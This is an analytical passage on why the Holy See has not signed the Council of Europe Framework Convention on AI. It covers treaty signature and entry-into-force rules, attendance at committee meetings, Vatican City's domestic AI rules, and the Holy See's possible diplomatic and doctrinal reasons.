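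Many legal standards start out vague, and courts make them more precise case by case. The European Court of Human Rights did this with dignity in *Bouyid v. Belgium*, a case brought by two brothers who said police officers had slapped them at a police station. In 2013 a panel of judges found that the slaps were not serious enough to breach the ban on degrading treatment. The court's Grand Chamber disagreed in 2015, reasoning that police who slap a person under their control attack that person's dignity. Autonomy would explain the decision far less well, because the wrong lay more in the humiliation than in any choice the brothers had lost.

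The reply works less well for the Framework Convention, because the Strasbourg court does not hear complaints under it. National courts and regulators will have to interpret Article 7, and may do so differently in each country. The Vatican's fuller account of dignity could help them with some questions, such as why a person is more than a set of data. It would help less where it depends on belief in God, because a court in a secular state could not give that belief as its reason.

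## Signature status and Vatican diplomacy since September 2024

The Holy See had not signed the Framework Convention by 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database. On that date, the database listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

There is no sign that the Holy See has since signed the convention. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) has entries for 5 and 9 November, all on other treaties. As of 28 November, the Council of Europe's AI news page had reported no signature since Albania's on 15 June. The organisation publicises signatures of this treaty, so it would probably have announced one by the Holy See.

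### Who may sign, and when the treaty takes effect

Article 30 opens the treaty for signature to the Council of Europe's member states, the European Union and "the non-member States which have participated in its elaboration". It sets no deadline for signing and no minimum level of participation in the drafting. The Holy See attended only four of the ten plenaries, but the Council of Europe's page on the treaty lists it among the states that took part, so it almost certainly has the right to sign.

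Because the Holy See took part in drafting the convention, it can sign at any time without anyone's approval. Under Article 31, a non-member state that did not take part must wait until the treaty is in force and then receive an invitation from the Committee of Ministers, which requires the agreement of every existing party.

The treaty must first be ratified by five signatories, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. It then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, during a session of the Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state, its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. The same would apply to the Holy See.

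The requirement for three member states could delay the treaty for some time. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Canada, Israel and Moldova described efforts to speed up ratification and adapt their domestic rules at a committee meeting in April 2026. A conference in Zurich in September was due to discuss Switzerland's path to ratification. If all four countries ratified, the treaty would have five ratifications, including the EU's, but it would still not be in force because only Moldova and Switzerland are member states. Even if enough states ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

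The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the convention's "first Party", which could suggest that the treaty already applies. Some websites also wrongly say that it entered into force in November 2025, when nobody had yet ratified it.

### The other negotiating states

Five of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the convention have signed it, and six have not. The table gives their signature dates and the size of their delegations at two later meetings of the Council of Europe's AI committees.

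| State | Signed | Delegates, November 2025 | Delegates, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | No | 8 | Sent apologies |
| Australia | No | Not listed | 2 |
| Canada | 11 February 2025 | 6 | 4 |
| Costa Rica | No | 5 | 3 |
| Holy See | No | 1 | 1 |
| Israel | 5 September 2024 | 2 | 7 |
| Japan | 11 February 2025 | 7 | 4 |
| Mexico | No | 1 | 1 |
| Peru | No | Not listed | Sent apologies |
| United States | 5 September 2024 | Sent apologies | 1 |
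| Uruguay | 2 September 2025 | 5 | 2 |

The Holy See's position is therefore not unusual for a non-member, and attendance is a poor guide to whether a state will sign. Mexico was represented at all ten plenaries of the negotiations but has not signed either. Argentina had eight people listed for the November 2025 meeting but had not signed. The United States signed on the first day and missed that meeting.

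The Holy See looks more unusual beside the other small states of Europe. Andorra and San Marino signed on the day the treaty opened, and Liechtenstein followed in February 2025. All three have small administrations, so size alone can't explain why the Holy See has not signed, although they are all much larger than Vatican City State. (Monaco, another very small state, has not signed.)

Fifteen of the 46 member states have signed. The 27 members that belong to the EU have not signed separately from it, and the only other members that have not signed are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

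The Council of Europe has asked all the other states that took part in the negotiations to sign and ratify the convention "as quickly as possible", and has offered its secretariat's help. This request appears in speaking points for Gianluca Esposito, the Council's director general for human rights and the rule of law, dated less than two weeks after the first signatures (*Exchange with the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*, 2024). The request covered the Holy See without naming it. In April 2026 Esposito again urged work towards ratification and an early entry into force.

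### Attendance after the adoption

The Holy See went back to the Council of Europe's AI meetings after the treaty was finished. The Council of Europe's participant list for the CAI's fourteenth plenary, held in Strasbourg from 3 to 5 November 2025, includes one representative of the Holy See, Father Gové. It describes him as a researcher at the "AI and Humanity Lab" but doesn't give his first name or the lab's location.

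The CAI's mandate ended in December 2025. Its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), first met in Strasbourg from 15 to 17 April 2026. The Council of Europe lists Gové as the Holy See's representative there too. The participant lists for both meetings mark those who joined online, and he is not marked on either, so he probably attended both in person. Australia, Costa Rica, Israel, Mexico and Uruguay took part in the April meeting only online.

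These two appearances improve on the end of the negotiations, when the Holy See missed five plenaries in a row. But its delegate Gové, like the theologian Paolo Benanti before him, seems to be an academic rather than a government lawyer. Canada's delegation in April included a justice department lawyer and two foreign ministry officials, the sort of people who would prepare a ratification.

At the April meeting, under an agenda item on signatures and ratifications, North Macedonia announced a signing ceremony and the EU said it expected to finish its ratification within about a month. The draft report does not mention the Holy See under this or any other item. It seldom attributes remarks to particular states, so Gové may well have spoken, but it would probably have recorded an announcement that the Holy See planned to sign.

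Much of the committee's work now concerns HUDERIA, a method for assessing the risks that an AI system poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States can help develop it without having signed the treaty. The committee is also studying new uses of AI, and its members named AI companions as an area of particular interest. *Antiqua et Nova* discusses these at length, so a Holy See delegate would have something to contribute. No written contribution by Gové is publicly known.

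CDNET met again from 21 to 23 October 2026, with 170 participants in person and online. The Council of Europe's announcement says observer states were represented but does not name them, so it does not show whether the Holy See attended.

### Vatican City's own rules

Vatican City State adopted its own rules on AI three months after the treaty opened for signature. The Pontifical Commission for Vatican City State, which legislates for the territory on the Pope's behalf, issued them on 16 December 2024, and they took effect on 1 January 2025. The rules prohibit uses of AI that discriminate against people, harm them through subliminal manipulation or exclude people with disabilities. Courts may use AI for research and organisation, but only a judge may interpret the law. A commission of five officials monitors the use of AI and prepares more detailed rules.

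These rules partly overlap with the Framework Convention and would make it easier for the Holy See to join, since existing law can count towards compliance. They would probably not be enough, because Article 26 requires each party to have an oversight body that works independently and impartially, with the necessary powers and resources. Five officials from the administration they are supposed to oversee would have difficulty meeting that standard.

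The rules are also domestic law, which the Vatican can change without consulting anybody, and they create no obligations to other states. They do not apply to the Catholic Church's schools, hospitals and dioceses around the world, which are governed by the laws of the countries they are in. Ratifying the treaty would not change this for the dioceses, since they are not public authorities of the Holy See.

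In May 2026 the Vatican released *Magnifica Humanitas* and set up an Interdicasterial Commission on AI, which brings together several departments (dicasteries) of its central administration. The commission may improve coordination between the people who write papal texts on AI and the diplomats who follow negotiations, but it does not change the Holy See's legal position under the treaty.

### Paris and the United Nations

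The Holy See has been willing to support non-binding international texts on AI. It supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI from a summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, the same day that Canada and Japan signed the Framework Convention. The Holy See had not signed the convention at that point. The United States and the United Kingdom had already signed it, but they declined to support the Paris statement.

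Supporting a summit statement is only partly comparable to signing a treaty, because a few officials can decide to support a statement, while signing a treaty normally requires legal advice and formal authorisation. The Holy See's support for the statement still shows that it is willing to take part in AI diplomacy outside the UN and to support a text that does not fully reflect Catholic teaching.

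The Holy See is a permanent observer at the UN, where it has spoken about AI repeatedly, including in September 2025 and in June and July 2026. In September 2026, its Secretary of State, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, called for international cooperation on AI. The Holy See has long argued at UN meetings for a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons, and for a moratorium until governments conclude one. The Framework Convention excludes national defence, so no such agreement is possible under it.

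The Holy See's calls for cooperation do not show whether it intends to sign the Framework Convention. Its intentions would be clearer if it had held up the treaty as a model or criticised it as inadequate.

### Possible reasons for not signing

The Holy See has given no known public explanation for its absence from the register, which does not record why a state is absent. Any account of its reasons is therefore an inference from its past conduct and the text of the treaty.

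The Holy See's record with other treaties makes the absence of its signature less surprising. None of the six Council of Europe conventions it had ratified by 2010 is a comparable human-rights treaty. The closest precedent is the 1997 convention on biomedicine, which the Holy See followed as an observer during drafting and has not joined. Catholic teaching on the human embryo offers an obvious reason, because that convention leaves room for states to allow research on embryos, but the Framework Convention contains no comparable provision.

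The Holy See does join human-rights treaties at the UN. It ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1990, with a reservation (a statement limiting what a state accepts) that the convention's application must be compatible with the particular nature of Vatican City State. It could not attach a similar reservation to the Framework Convention, because Article 34, in the text published by the European Commission, allows only one, for federal states whose regions have their own powers. If the Holy See wanted to protect the territory's unusual constitution, it would have to rely on a declaration explaining how it understands the text, which is weaker than a reservation.

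The treaty's obligations on democracy are the least suited to Vatican City, whose Fundamental Law gives the Pope full legislative, executive and judicial power. Article 5 requires parties to take measures that seek to stop the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, "including the principle of the separation of powers". It also requires each party to seek to protect "its democratic processes", including fair access to public debate, but Vatican City has few such processes because it is an absolute monarchy.

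This is probably more of an embarrassment than a legal obstacle. Article 5 does not require a party to become a democracy or separate its powers. The Holy See could largely comply by ensuring that its own AI systems do not interfere with elections or courts elsewhere. But it would have to report regularly to a conference made up mostly of elected governments on how it was carrying out a treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which some Vatican officials may not want to do.

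Outside scrutiny by itself is unlikely to be the problem. Since 2011 the Holy See has let Moneyval, the Council of Europe's committee against money laundering, evaluate its financial controls, and it has created a financial supervisor to meet international standards. It had a strong incentive to do so, because foreign banks could have refused to deal with the Vatican. The Framework Convention puts no similar pressure on states that stay out.

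The references to gender equality in the preamble and Article 10 are another possible difficulty. The Holy See often attaches statements to UN documents explaining that it understands "gender" in terms of biological sex. However, it tends to state such objections openly. It helped negotiate the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, then announced at the adoption in 2006 that it could not sign because of a reference to reproductive health. Archbishop Gallagher raised no such objection when the Council of Europe adopted the AI treaty, which makes a doctrinal objection less likely but does not rule one out.

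The exclusion of defence may have made the treaty less interesting to the Vatican, since autonomous weapons are a main concern of its AI diplomacy. But this is a weak reason for not signing, because a state can join a treaty on civilian AI and still ask for another one on weapons. A stronger reason would be a concern that signing would look like approval of the exclusion, but the Holy See has supported other incomplete texts.

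It is more plausible that the Holy See prefers to work through the UN. Pope Francis addressed his call for a binding treaty to all nations, and most of the world's Catholics live outside Europe. The Holy See might not want to be associated with a text that 46 European states drafted with a few partners. But the convention's preamble describes a "globally applicable legal framework", and interest has spread well beyond Europe. Ghana sent delegates to both of the later meetings, and South Korea and Egypt have asked for observer status on the new committee. The Council of Europe also promotes its work on technology at the UN, so the two routes are largely compatible.

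Most of these reasons would explain a failure to ratify better than a failure to sign. Signing alone would not oblige the Holy See to set up an oversight body, report to anyone or help pay for the Conference of the Parties, to which non-members must contribute once they ratify. It could sign and then wait to ratify, as it did for at least 17 years with the convention on film co-production. The negotiators were also divided over how the treaty should cover private companies, and it leaves parties a choice. Norway has declared that it will apply the main obligations to companies, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". Either option should be easy for the Holy See, whose territory has almost no private economy.

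The Holy See has therefore most likely not signed because the treaty is a low priority, and perhaps also because of some unease about its provisions on democracy. It sent at most one person to each plenary of the negotiations, and a single researcher has represented it since. The Vatican has given AI itself more attention, producing an encyclical, a doctrinal note and its own rules on the subject. The death of Pope Francis in April 2025 and the election of Leo XIV in May may have delayed some decisions, but they can't explain a delay of more than two years.

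The Holy See has lost very little so far by delaying its signature. It can attend meetings of the committee that looks after the treaty, and it can still sign. Delay will matter somewhat more once the treaty is in force. The Conference of the Parties will then be able to propose amendments and recommend how states should interpret the treaty's provisions, including the undefined term "human dignity" in Article 7. Only parties are members of the Conference, which has yet to adopt the rules of procedure that will determine whether observers can attend or speak.
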